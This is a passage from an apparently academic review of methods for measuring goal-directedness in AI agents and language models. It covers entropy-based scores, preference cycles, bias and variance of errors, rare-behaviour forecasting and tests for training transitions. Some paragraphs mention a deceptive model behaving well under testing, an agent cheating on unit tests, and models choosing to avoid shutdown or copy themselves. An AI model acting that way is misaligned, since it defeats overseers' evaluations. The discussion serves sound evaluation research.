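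The two policies differ completely at the fork, so the difference in their scores isn't a discontinuity. If the agent went left half the time, it would score about 1.3, and changing that probability gradually would change the score gradually. The same holds for any problem with finitely many states, actions and steps. For any finite β, the quality of the prediction changes continuously with the agent's policy. Taking the best prediction can make the score's slope change suddenly, but it can't make the score jump, because the score is a convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state.

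A continuous score can still rise very steeply. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. An optimal policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8, but an agent that acted at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4, and one that acted at random 50% of the time scored 0.2. This is probably because the policies MEG compares an agent with seldom make costly mistakes, while the random moves ignored the cost. An agent whose rate of random moves fell steadily to zero would seem to gain most of its measured goal-directedness at the very end.

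A small change in a network can also cause a large change in its policy. If an agent always takes the action it rates highest, its behaviour can switch completely when two ratings cross, and MEG then jumps. The change in behaviour is real, but testers with access to the ratings could anticipate it.

When the goal is unknown, the researchers calculate MEG for a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score. In CliffWorld, they used a small neural network to represent the utility of each square and adjusted it together with β. The agent that moved at random 10% of the time then scored 26.1, compared with 34.3 for the optimal policy, a much smaller drop than before. But the search can miss the best utility function and give a score that is too low. The estimates for the optimal policy varied between searches, so a jump between checkpoints could just mean that one search went better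 than the other.

MEG also depends on how difficult the goal is. When the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the known goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies did well. With an unknown goal, the score stayed at about 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better.

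### Whether prediction separates effort from ability

The set of policies covers every level of success, but MEG still gives a higher score to an agent that succeeds more often. The difference between MEG and the Everitt ratio shows up if the mouse has to find the cheese by smell and its return is the chance of getting it:

| Mouse | Correct when fully using its nose | Correct in practice | Everitt ratio | MEG |
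|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak nose, careful | 80% | 80% | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Good nose, careful | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Good nose, careless | 100% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| No sense of smell | 50% | 50% | undefined | 0 |

If the careful mouse's nose suddenly improved, MEG would jump while the ratio stayed at 1. If the careless mouse with a good nose suddenly became careful, both scores would jump. If a mouse gained a better nose but became careless enough to cancel the benefit, MEG would not change while the ratio fell. A jump in both scores is therefore better evidence of a change in goal-directedness than a jump in MEG alone, provided the estimate of ability is sound.

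Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related problem with behaviour that makes no difference to the outcome. If a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns, moving randomly gets it there as well as any other behaviour. They suggest that accounting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could help here. But when no choice makes a difference, the full-ability and random returns are equal, so the ratio is undefined. MEG is zero if an agent can't affect its utility at all, though Rajcic and Søgaard think the result may depend on how one models the choices. They also object that MEG treats the agent as acting alone. The calculation quickly becomes intractable once two mice react to each other's moves.

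An agent's goal can also reverse completely without changing its MEG score. MEG measures only how well the utility function predicts behaviour, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same 0.69 as one that always seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues mention fixing this by making the score negative for an agent that does worse than chance. When the goal is unknown, an agent could switch to another goal and pursue it just as consistently, and its score might not change. Testers would have to report the best-fitting utility function along with the score.

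For language models, it is unclear what outcomes the utility function should cover. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions, so the text a model writes can't serve as the outcome. Calculating MEG also requires running many alternative policies in the agent's environment. MacDermott and colleagues have done this only for small problems and think it may be intractable for large ones.

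### Recognising policies that maximise some reward

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) measure goal-directedness without having to specify a goal. They measure how typical a policy is of policies that maximise some reward, compared with policies made with less regard for reward. They generate policies in three ways. In the first, they choose every action at random. In the second, they assign a random reward to every move between states and find a policy that is optimal or nearly so. The third is the same except that they reward only some of the moves, so a successful policy should have to look further ahead.

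The score compares two of these methods:

score = probability that the more goal-directed method produces the policy / probability that the other one does

With ten states and four actions, there are 4^10 policies, or about a million. A policy that came up once for every thousand random reward functions would score about 1,000 compared with random choice. These policies take a fixed action in each state, so no continuous path connects one to the next. Xu and Rivera point out that a tiny change in the rewards can alter which policies are optimal. For example, if two routes to a reward are equally good, a slight bonus on one makes every policy that takes the other suboptimal.

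Xu and Rivera can't calculate these probabilities directly because there are too many possible reward functions, so they train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two methods. If the classifier gives a probability c that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, the policy's score is c / (1 − c). A policy scores 1 at c = 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, so a small gain in the classifier's confidence can look like a huge gain in goal-directedness. Plotting the logarithm of the score reduces this effect. Xu and Rivera expect that c could cluster near 0 or 1 when the two methods are easy to tell apart. They suggest splitting the comparison into several smaller steps by adding intermediate methods between the two.

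To test the idea, they generated 10,000 small decision problems. The classifier could tell optimal policies from random ones, and the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, which optimal policies did less often. But the classifier did poorly at telling policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense rewards, the comparison meant to detect foresight.

Such a classifier could detect an agent's sudden change from aimless behaviour to pursuing some reward, even if nobody knew which reward. It would probably miss a switch between two goals if both policies were equally typical of reward maximisation. Like MEG, it doesn't separate goal-directedness from ability, because a policy has to be nearly optimal to score well.

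Xu and Rivera also tried the approach on Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies on mathematics problems, calculating the loss on every token, on ten tokens or on one, to mimic dense and sparse rewards. A classifier trained on the activations of models fine-tuned on one set of problems placed models fine-tuned on another set in the right order, with the one-token models scoring as the most goal-directed. But these models only answered mathematics problems, so the result shows that the classifier can recognise how developers trained a model, and is little evidence of how persistently the model pursues a goal. On the checkpoints of a real training run, the classifier's score might jump when developers switched from training the model to predict every token to rewarding it for finishing tasks, before its behaviour had changed much.

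## Consistency of preferences and errors as a sign of goals

An agent that wants something should choose it consistently, and if it wants the wrong thing, its failures should lead to the same wrong outcome each time. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of goals by testing whether a model's preferences form a stable ranking and whether its errors repeat. These tests do not require estimating the model's full ability or guessing its goal. However, changes in either measure can result more from the formula used to calculate it than from changes in the model.

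### Preferences that form a circle

In decision theory, an agent's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. When both hold over a list of outcomes, one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. No set of numbers fits an agent that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

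Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such cycles in 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and put the options in both orders. They then drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability of a cycle. It fell sharply in more capable models, to below 1% in the largest.

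Suppose a model's underlying ranking is x, then y, then z, and each of its answers follows this ranking with probability q, independently of the others. Its three answers can form a cycle in two ways. It can get x over y and y over z right but put z over x, which has probability q²(1 − q). Or it can get those two wrong and put x over z, which has probability q(1 − q)². Adding them gives

cycle rate = q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q)

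The cycle rate is 25% at q = 0.5, 9% at q = 0.9 and 1% at q = 0.99. The formula has no threshold, so a steady rise in q can't make the cycle rate jump. But early progress can be hard to see in the cycle rate, because raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers it by one percentage point, while raising q from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by nine.

Mazeika and colleagues plot the logarithm of the cycle rate, which exaggerates the late part of the fall. The rate falls by a factor of less than three as q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and by a factor of about nine as q rises from 0.9 to 0.99. On that chart, a model that improved at a constant pace would seem to change little for a long time and then quickly become coherent.

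A low average cycle rate can also hide outcomes that a model doesn't rank at all. A rate of 1% could mean that the model follows its ranking 99% of the time on every pair, or that it orders 96% of the triples perfectly and answers at random on the other 4%.

Ability also affects the result, because a model has to understand the options to rank them consistently. Some of the outcomes were sums of money, such as $10 and $500,000, and the smallest models may have failed to understand the text rather than lacked a preference. The charts of confidence and cycles compare models from several families by their MMLU scores, so they don't show when any one model began to rank outcomes consistently.

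### How hard labels change the curve

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a set of utilities could predict each model's choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give a probability of 50%, and a large gap between them gives one near 0 or 100%. The researchers fitted the means and deviations to some of a model's choices and tested them on others. To calculate accuracy, they converted the probabilities to hard labels, so a 51% preference for x counted the same as a 99% preference.

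This makes utility accuracy a thresholded score. The table below compares it with the cycle rate in a simplified case, where q is the same for every pair and the testers collect 20 answers per pair. The last column gives the share of pairs on which the majority answer follows the underlying ranking, with ties split evenly. This share is also the accuracy of a utility model that has recovered the ranking exactly.

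| Answers that follow the ranking | Cycle rate | Utility accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 24% | 81% |
| 70% | 21% | 97% |
| 80% | 16% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9% | 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 100% |

By the time 70% of answers follow the ranking, accuracy has almost finished rising and the cycle rate has barely begun to fall. Someone who looked only at accuracy would therefore conclude that coherent preferences appeared much earlier than the cycle rate suggests, and that they then stopped developing. Real preferences vary in strength, which should spread the rise in accuracy over a wider range of models. That may be why the published accuracy increases steadily with scale.

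The average confidence of a model's choices also rose with scale, but confidence is weak evidence by itself. A model that settled each pair by tossing a coin once and then stuck to the result would be completely confident but still have cycles in 25% of triples. Mazeika and colleagues make a similar point, which is why they also measure transitivity.

### Forced choices and changes of wording

A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" doesn't let a model answer that two outcomes are equally good. This matters for the study's most striking claims, such as that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that a model rated lives in different countries more equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint than on a four-point scale without one, where it ranked some countries above others.

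Mazeika and colleagues had a partial answer to this criticism. Some models choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for, and the researchers interpret this as indifference. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, but it always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts consistent "A" answers as a 50–50 preference, and this made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

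So a forced choice can register indifference. It may still overstate weak preferences, because a model that would call two lives equal if allowed to may slightly favour one when it has to choose, and the utility model converts a repeated slight preference into an exchange rate. Averaging over orders is also essential for counting cycles, because a model that always picked the first option would show no cycles if testers always listed the outcomes in the same order.

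The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), a study of moral preferences, asked the same questions in several ways and found inconsistencies that did not appear with a single phrasing. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and after long passages of software engineering. The resulting utilities were strongly correlated, but they report these correlations only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so it is unclear whether weaker models are as stable. If they aren't, some of the apparent growth in coherence could come from models becoming less sensitive to wording.

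### Whether a ranking affects what a model does

Even a perfectly consistent ranking need not be a goal. A program that always picks the alphabetically first description would have no cycles and a utility accuracy of 100%. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, a model is goal-directed only if it uses its abilities to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

Mazeika and colleagues took a step in this direction by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility outcome more than 60% of the time. This is another thresholded score, because naming the second-best of many outcomes counts as a miss. The model also still only has to state a choice.

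*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated the utilities of seven models and then tested whether their preferences affected their effort. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. The stated consequence was sometimes an outcome the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which found no reliable difference in quality. Other cues in the prompt did change the quality of the same models' work, so the test could evidently detect a change. This is good evidence that a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for those it prefers, at least on tasks like these.

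### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined failures instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting without any consistent aim. They ran each model on the same question at least 30 times in most experiments and divided its error into two parts:

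error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by retraining a model several times. Here the model stays the same, and the variation comes from the random choice of words and, on some tests, from different worked examples in the prompt. Over a set of questions,

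error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A score of 0 means the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and a score close to 1 means its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the word "incoherence" for this ratio, and the researchers later adopted the narrower term.

For multiple-choice tests, their main version of the formula uses cross-entropy. The version for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix faults in real software, is easier to follow. Each unit test of the repaired software counts as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If a test passes with probability a, the average squared error is 1 − a, the squared bias is (1 − a)² and the variance is a(1 − a). Therefore

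error-incoherence on one test = a(1 − a) / (1 − a) = a

On a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. An agent that always fails scores 0, and one that fails once in ten attempts scores 0.9. As an agent gets better at a test, its remaining failures therefore automatically look less consistent. Across many tests, the score is the average pass rate, with each test weighted by how often the agent fails it.

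The same calculation works for preferences. If each comparison counts as a test that a model passes by following its underlying ranking, the variance is q(1 − q), which is also the cycle rate, and the error-incoherence is q:

| Answers that follow the ranking | Cycle rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.90 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99 |

Going down the table, the model appears more coherent by its cycle rate but less coherent by its error-incoherence. The cycle rate depends on how often answers conflict, while error-incoherence depends on the kind of errors that remain, however few. The two papers can therefore both be right, one in reporting that preferences become more consistent with scale and the other that errors sometimes become less consistent.

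### Longer reasoning and larger models

In summer 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. Besides SWE-bench, they used MMLU, GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), and questions about topics such as self-preservation and accepting changes to one's training objectives. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

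A reader of the blog post objected that this was obvious, since harder tasks cause more mistakes. But mistakes can become more frequent without becoming less consistent. On a single unit test, greater difficulty lowers error-incoherence, because an agent that always fails has an error-incoherence of 0. For error-incoherence on SWE-bench to rise with length, more of the failures must come from tests that the agent sometimes passes.

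To separate length from difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had similar accuracy to shorter ones but much higher error-incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a forum post, suggests that this comes from the multiple-choice format rather than from the models. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a longer one could plausibly lead to any of them. The objection is reasonable for multiple choice, though it applies less directly to SWE-bench, which has no list of options.

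The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Performance improved with size in every group. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, with a lot of noise. Results on GPQA were similar. Among the other model families they tested, Google's Gemma3 showed the same upward trend on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama3 did not.

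In a more controlled experiment, small networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended up closer to that point. As network size increased, bias shrank faster than variance, so inconsistent errors made up a growing share of the remaining error.

### A change in which errors remain

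Error-incoherence can jump without any change in how consistently a model fails. Suppose a test has two groups of questions. The model's total error is 4 on each, with a variance of 1 on the first group and 3 on the second:

| | First group (variance / error) | Second group (variance / error) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 8 = 0.50 |
| After solving the first group | 0 / 0 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 = 0.75 |

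The model makes the same errors on the second group as before, with the same scatter. Its score rises only because the more consistent errors are gone. If it had solved the second group instead, the score would have fallen to 0.25. A model that suddenly learned to answer one kind of question could therefore seem to gain or lose a consistent aim, depending on the kind of question.

Sorting the questions by difficulty, as Hägele and colleagues did, reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because each group still contains a mixture. The effect may help explain the fall on easy questions. If occasional slips disappear first as models get larger, the questions that the models always get wrong will account for more of the remaining error. Some of those questions may have faulty answer keys. The researchers assume the keys are correct, so a model that always answered such a question correctly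 would seem to be consistently wrong.

The score also becomes hard to interpret when errors are rare. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is close to 1, although it almost never makes an error.

Combining several attempts also changes the score, even though the model and any goals it has stay the same. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same. With a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, averaging 32 attempts would lower the error-incoherence from 0.75 to about 0.09.

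### Whether a repeated error shows a goal

The LessWrong post objects that a consistent error often comes from a lack of ability. The small networks in the bowl experiment missed the lowest point because they couldn't calculate the steps well enough, so their bias is no sign that they were aiming somewhere else. The grid agent studied by Arghal and colleagues could repeat a wrong move because it had misplaced the goal square on its internal map. The post adds that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

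In replies to the post, members of the research team agreed about the broken model and conceded that some of their writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety. One suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. But they defended the method, arguing that trends measured in current systems are a better guide to future failures than thought experiments.

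Consistency may still help rule out goals. One commenter reasoned that an AI with a powerful general planner and the wrong objective would usually know the best action for that objective and take it every time. Its failures would then be consistent, so highly variable failures are some evidence against such a system. This seems right as a rough rule, but there are exceptions. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors, for example, is to choose at random, so an agent whose only goal is to win could still act differently each time.

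A deceptive model is a more worrying exception. The post's author objected that a model might behave well under testing in order to pursue its own goal later. A member of the team replied that this would show up as bias, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But the bias can be measured only if the test includes a situation in which the model acts on its goal. If the model answers every question correctly, there is no error to divide into bias and variance. An agent that found a way to cheat on the unit tests in SWE-bench would also have no measured error, even though it had consistently pursued the wrong goal.

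Variable errors don't prove that a model has no goal either. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, distinguishes three kinds of agent: one that loses track of its instructions during a long task, one that never looks for the information it needs, and one that understands the situation but weighs its values wrongly. Its author predicts that lost instructions cause most of the inconsistency in long tasks, and suggests testing this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the agent decides. If the error disappeared, the agent would have had the knowledge and ability to act correctly, and would have failed because it lost track of the goal. The author had not yet run the experiment.

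## How to test for a real transition in goal-directedness

Every measure of agency covered so far can jump without a sudden change in the model, and can also miss a sudden change when there is one. A test for a transition therefore needs several measurements of the same model at many points in training. It should first rule out simpler explanations for a jump, such as the choice of score, too few runs or a gain in ability.

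### Scoring the same runs twice

Schaeffer and colleagues kept GPT-3's outputs fixed and changed only how they were scored. A tester can do the same with an agent by scoring each recorded run twice, once as complete or incomplete and once on a continuous measure, such as the probability the agent assigned to the correct next action. If only the completion rate jumps, the scoring method is the likely cause.

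The tester can then predict the completion curve. This means starting the agent at each step of the task, with all the earlier steps done correctly, and recording how often it fails there. If e_i is the failure rate at step i and failures are independent,

predicted completion = (1 − e_1) × (1 − e_2) × … × (1 − e_n)

Only a departure from this prediction is evidence that something changed besides the agent making fewer slips. The failure rates have to be measured in tests separate from the full runs. If e_i were instead the share of full runs reaching step i that failed there, the product of the (1 − e_i) terms would equal the actual completion rate no matter what the agent did.

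Actual completion may be lower than predicted because one mistake leads to others or because the agent gives up. It may be higher because the agent repairs its mistakes. A gap that grows quickly might indicate a transition in goal-directedness, but a constant gap doesn't. If the failure rates drop suddenly, the transition is in ability.

When a series of model sizes has no step-level data, researchers can use the exact-match formula as a rougher check. If success rises faster than the formula allows, as Hu and colleagues found on some tasks, at least one step isn't following the formula or the model has found another way to do the task.

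### How many runs it takes

If an agent completes a task in 0.5% of runs, the chance of seeing no success in n independent runs is 0.995^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 598

A tester therefore needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. When successes are rare, the number of runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the success rate. The table gives the success rate at which an agent would still fail every run 5% of the time.

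| Runs, all failed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

METR's usual six runs per task are enough for an average over many tasks but too few to measure any one task well. Detecting a change in the success rate on a task takes far more runs than seeing one success. A tester needs about 4,700 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 0.5% from one of 1% at the usual 5% significance level.

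PassUntil, the method of Hu and colleagues, saves runs on easier tasks by stopping after r successes. It estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, but it is too high on average because an early lucky success raises it sharply. At a true rate of 0.5%, the estimate averages about 2.7% with r = 1 and 1% with r = 2. Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove this bias, which inflates the estimated success rates of weak models and so makes a real jump look smaller. The estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1), with r at least 2, is unbiased.

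Some signs of goal-directedness, such as resisting shutdown, may be too rare to appear even in this many runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such behaviour from elicitation probabilities, where each probability, p, is the chance that a model's response to a given prompt shows the behaviour. They convert each p to −log(−log p), fit a straight line relating the ten highest values to the logarithm of how rare they are, and extend the line to estimate the highest p in a much larger set of prompts.

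Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet synthetic multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that set a model's role. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability of a bad choice among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. On single questions, the forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. When no prompt in the smaller set had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in more open situations.

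These forecasts predict how the same model will behave on more prompts, not how the next model will behave. But a tester could track the behaviour's highest probabilities from checkpoint to checkpoint. If they rose steadily from one in a million to one in a hundred, the behaviour's first appearance in an ordinary test would not be evidence of a transition. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a related method for estimating how often random inputs make a particular token the model's top choice, and suggests using such estimates in the forecasts.

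### Forecasting a jump from weaker models

Testers would have more warning if they could forecast a jump from models that still score at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did this by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models began to improve on the task at a higher pretraining loss, when they were still weaker in general, and more examples moved this point further. The researchers treated accuracy as flat until the loss falls to a value E, after which it rises in a straight line, with

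E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the formula to checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which improvement began. On MMLU and GSM8K, the forecasts still worked when they were based only on models trained with about a quarter of the compute of the first model to improve. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which test common sense and grammar, they required models trained with about half that compute. The researchers also forecast that LLaMA 2, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters, would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about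 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this.

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the network or brings out an ability that is already there. This is a bigger problem for goal-directedness, because fine-tuning on examples of persistence might create the persistence the tester wanted to forecast. They also warn that the method may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills. It seems better suited to forecasting the separate skills an agent needs.

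Later methods do not change the weak model. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) looks for a score on a small model that tracks a large model's results, for example from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Its method, rBridge, measures how well the small model predicts a stronger model's written reasoning, giving more weight to tokens the stronger model was sure of.

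*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a method that needs only the text of an expert's solution. The researchers pass this text through a model and record, for example, how highly the model ranks each next token. A model that can't solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps. The researchers used data from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 from compute.

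For an agent, the text could be the record of a successful run, and the tester could track the probability that the model assigns to retrying after an error. The researchers haven't tried agent tasks. The method also can't show how a model handles its own mistakes, because the model predicts each token from the expert's preceding text rather than from its own output. A smooth curve from this method is weak evidence of gradual learning, since the researchers chose whichever of 80 candidate scores extrapolated best.

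### Separate goals, several seeds and frequent checkpoints

Testers should plot results for each task before averaging them. In three of the four forecasts by Hu and colleagues, fitting a separate curve to each test problem was more accurate than fitting one curve to the average. For HumanEval, the curve fitted to the average predicted 6.55%, but the actual result was 5.99%. Testers should also plot a separate curve for each of an agent's goals, because a switch from one goal to another could leave the average unchanged.

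The same applies to seeds, because runs can fall into two clusters with few results near the mean. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* checks for this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results are from the closest single-peaked distribution. If half of all runs learn a behaviour, six seeds give a 97% chance of seeing both outcomes. If only a fifth learn it, 14 seeds are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Using the same seed for models of different sizes doesn't hold chance constant, because their starting weights aren't meaningfully related.

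If measured goal-directedness jumps between two checkpoints, the tester needs to measure many more checkpoints between them. Kangaslahti and colleagues date breakthroughs with a rule that gives a date for any curve, even one without a breakthrough. A tester who uses this rule should therefore set a minimum jump size in advance, find the date with half the runs and confirm it with the other half. The tester should also check the training log, because a jump may coincide with a change of data or the start of training on rewards.

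### Ability and changes inside the network

A sudden change in behaviour could reflect a change in ability rather than in goal-directedness. To distinguish the two, the tester can repeat the subtask tests of Everitt and colleagues at each checkpoint and also record effort, such as how many times the agent measures a block. If the agent improves on the whole task while its subtask results stay the same, it is making more use of abilities it already had.

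Evidence from inside the network can help identify the cause of a transition. A probe might show that a record of the goal becomes readable at the checkpoint where the agent's behaviour changes. The tester would then have to alter that record to find out whether it causes the change. If it does, copying the record from the later checkpoint into the earlier one should make the agent more persistent, and removing it from the later one should make the agent less persistent. Performance on the subtasks should stay the same, because an alteration that damages basic skills would also stop the agent from finishing.

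This is hard in practice, as Arghal and colleagues found when they replaced activations in their grid agent. MacDermott and colleagues propose that future work apply their measure to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. This would test whether the network's behaviour serves something it represents internally.

### What each measure can get wrong

| Measure | Jump it can invent | Jump it can hide | Control |
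|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Steadily fewer slips compound over many steps | A new skill that is useless until the agent learns another | Predict completion from separate tests of each step |
| Steps completed | The agent gets past one hard step and then finishes many easy ones | A new skill needed only late in the task | Record where each run ends |
| Time horizon | A range of task lengths over which difficulty hardly changes; new tasks or a new rule on cheating | A new skill that few tasks need | Keep the tasks fixed and report each one |
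| Ability-adjusted ratio | Full-ability and random returns are nearly equal, so small errors cause large swings | Effort rises equally in the subtasks and the whole task | Report all three returns and a count of effort |
| Maximum entropy score | The last few random moves disappear; one search for a utility function goes better than another | The agent switches to another goal or reverses its goal | Repeat the search and report the best-fitting utility function |
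| Preference cycles | A logarithmic axis stretches the last part of a steady fall | One ranking replaces another; a few outcomes become ranked | Use a plain axis, both option orders and separate results by outcome |
| Error-incoherence | The model solves a group of questions, changing the mix of errors that remain | The agent pursues a wrong goal that still earns full marks | Report bias and variance separately for fixed questions |
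| Internal probes | The format of the activations changes and an old probe stops working | The network stores the goal in a form the probe can't read | Train new probes at each checkpoint and alter what they find |

### One jump with two explanations

Suppose a developer saves an agent at four points in training and gives each version 1,000 attempts at a 100-step task. The completion rate rises from 5% to 74% between the second and third checkpoints. The table shows two invented sets of additional data that both fit this curve. The slip rates come from testing each step separately, and the predictions assume the agent never repairs a mistake.

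| Training steps | Completion | Case A: slip rate | Case A: predicted completion | Case B: slip rate | Case B: predicted completion | Case B: slips repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0% | 30% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 40,000 | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| 60,000 | 74% | 0.3% | 74% | 2.8% | 6% | 89% |
| 80,000 | 97% | 0.03% | 97% | 2.6% | 7% | 99% |

In case A, the predicted completion rate matches the measured rate at every checkpoint. The slip rate falls tenfold from each checkpoint to the next, and its largest fall in percentage points comes before the completion rate has risen much. If this trend holds between checkpoints, the agent will complete about 39% of attempts at step 50,000. When testers plant mistakes in full runs, the agent repairs none of them at any checkpoint. These results show a steady decline in slips and no sign of a transition.

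In case B, the slip rate hardly changes after step 40,000, so the prediction stays below 10% while completion climbs to 97%. Completion rises because the agent starts to repair its mistakes. In checkpoints saved every 500 steps, it repairs fewer than 1% of them up to step 51,000 and 85% by step 52,000. When the tester presents planted mistakes as separate tasks, the agent repairs 99% of them at all four checkpoints. It could therefore repair mistakes all along, but it almost never did so during long tasks until after step 51,000.

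The tester then finds the same change on several unrelated goals. In six runs from new seeds, the change starts and ends between steps 45,000 and 70,000, and always takes no more than about 1,000 steps. Copying the attention patterns of a few heads from step 52,000 into the network at step 51,000 makes the earlier agent repair most of its mistakes without changing its slip rate. The change is a transition in goal-directedness as Everitt and colleagues define it.

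The conclusion about case B depends heavily on the separate test of ability. If the share of planted mistakes that the agent repaired on request had also risen from 1% to 99% at about step 51,000, the data would suggest a transition in ability. Neither version of the case would show that the agent has a goal of its own.

### What testers can do in practice

Because training a frontier model is expensive, developers rarely do it more than once. A tester might therefore establish that one training run went through a transition, but couldn't estimate how likely another run would be to go through one, or when.

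Repeated runs also take a lot of time when tasks are long. If one attempt takes an agent two hours, 600 attempts take 1,200 hours, and testing 20 checkpoints this way takes 24,000. It would take less time to apply a continuous score to recorded runs at every checkpoint and run all 600 attempts only at the few checkpoints around a suspected change.

Outsiders seldom see the checkpoints of frontier models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* used OLMo-3-7B for its forecasts during training because that model's developers had released enough checkpoints from both pretraining and later training. Outsiders can run the whole procedure on open models like this one, but larger models may learn persistence differently or at a different stage.

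Outsiders who can only query a finished model can rescore its runs, plant mistakes and test its abilities separately, and Everitt and colleagues have released their test framework as open source. But outsiders can't find out how quickly the model came to behave as it does. Developers could run the same tests during training and publish the results for each checkpoint without releasing the checkpoints, although outsiders would then have to trust the results or send an auditor.
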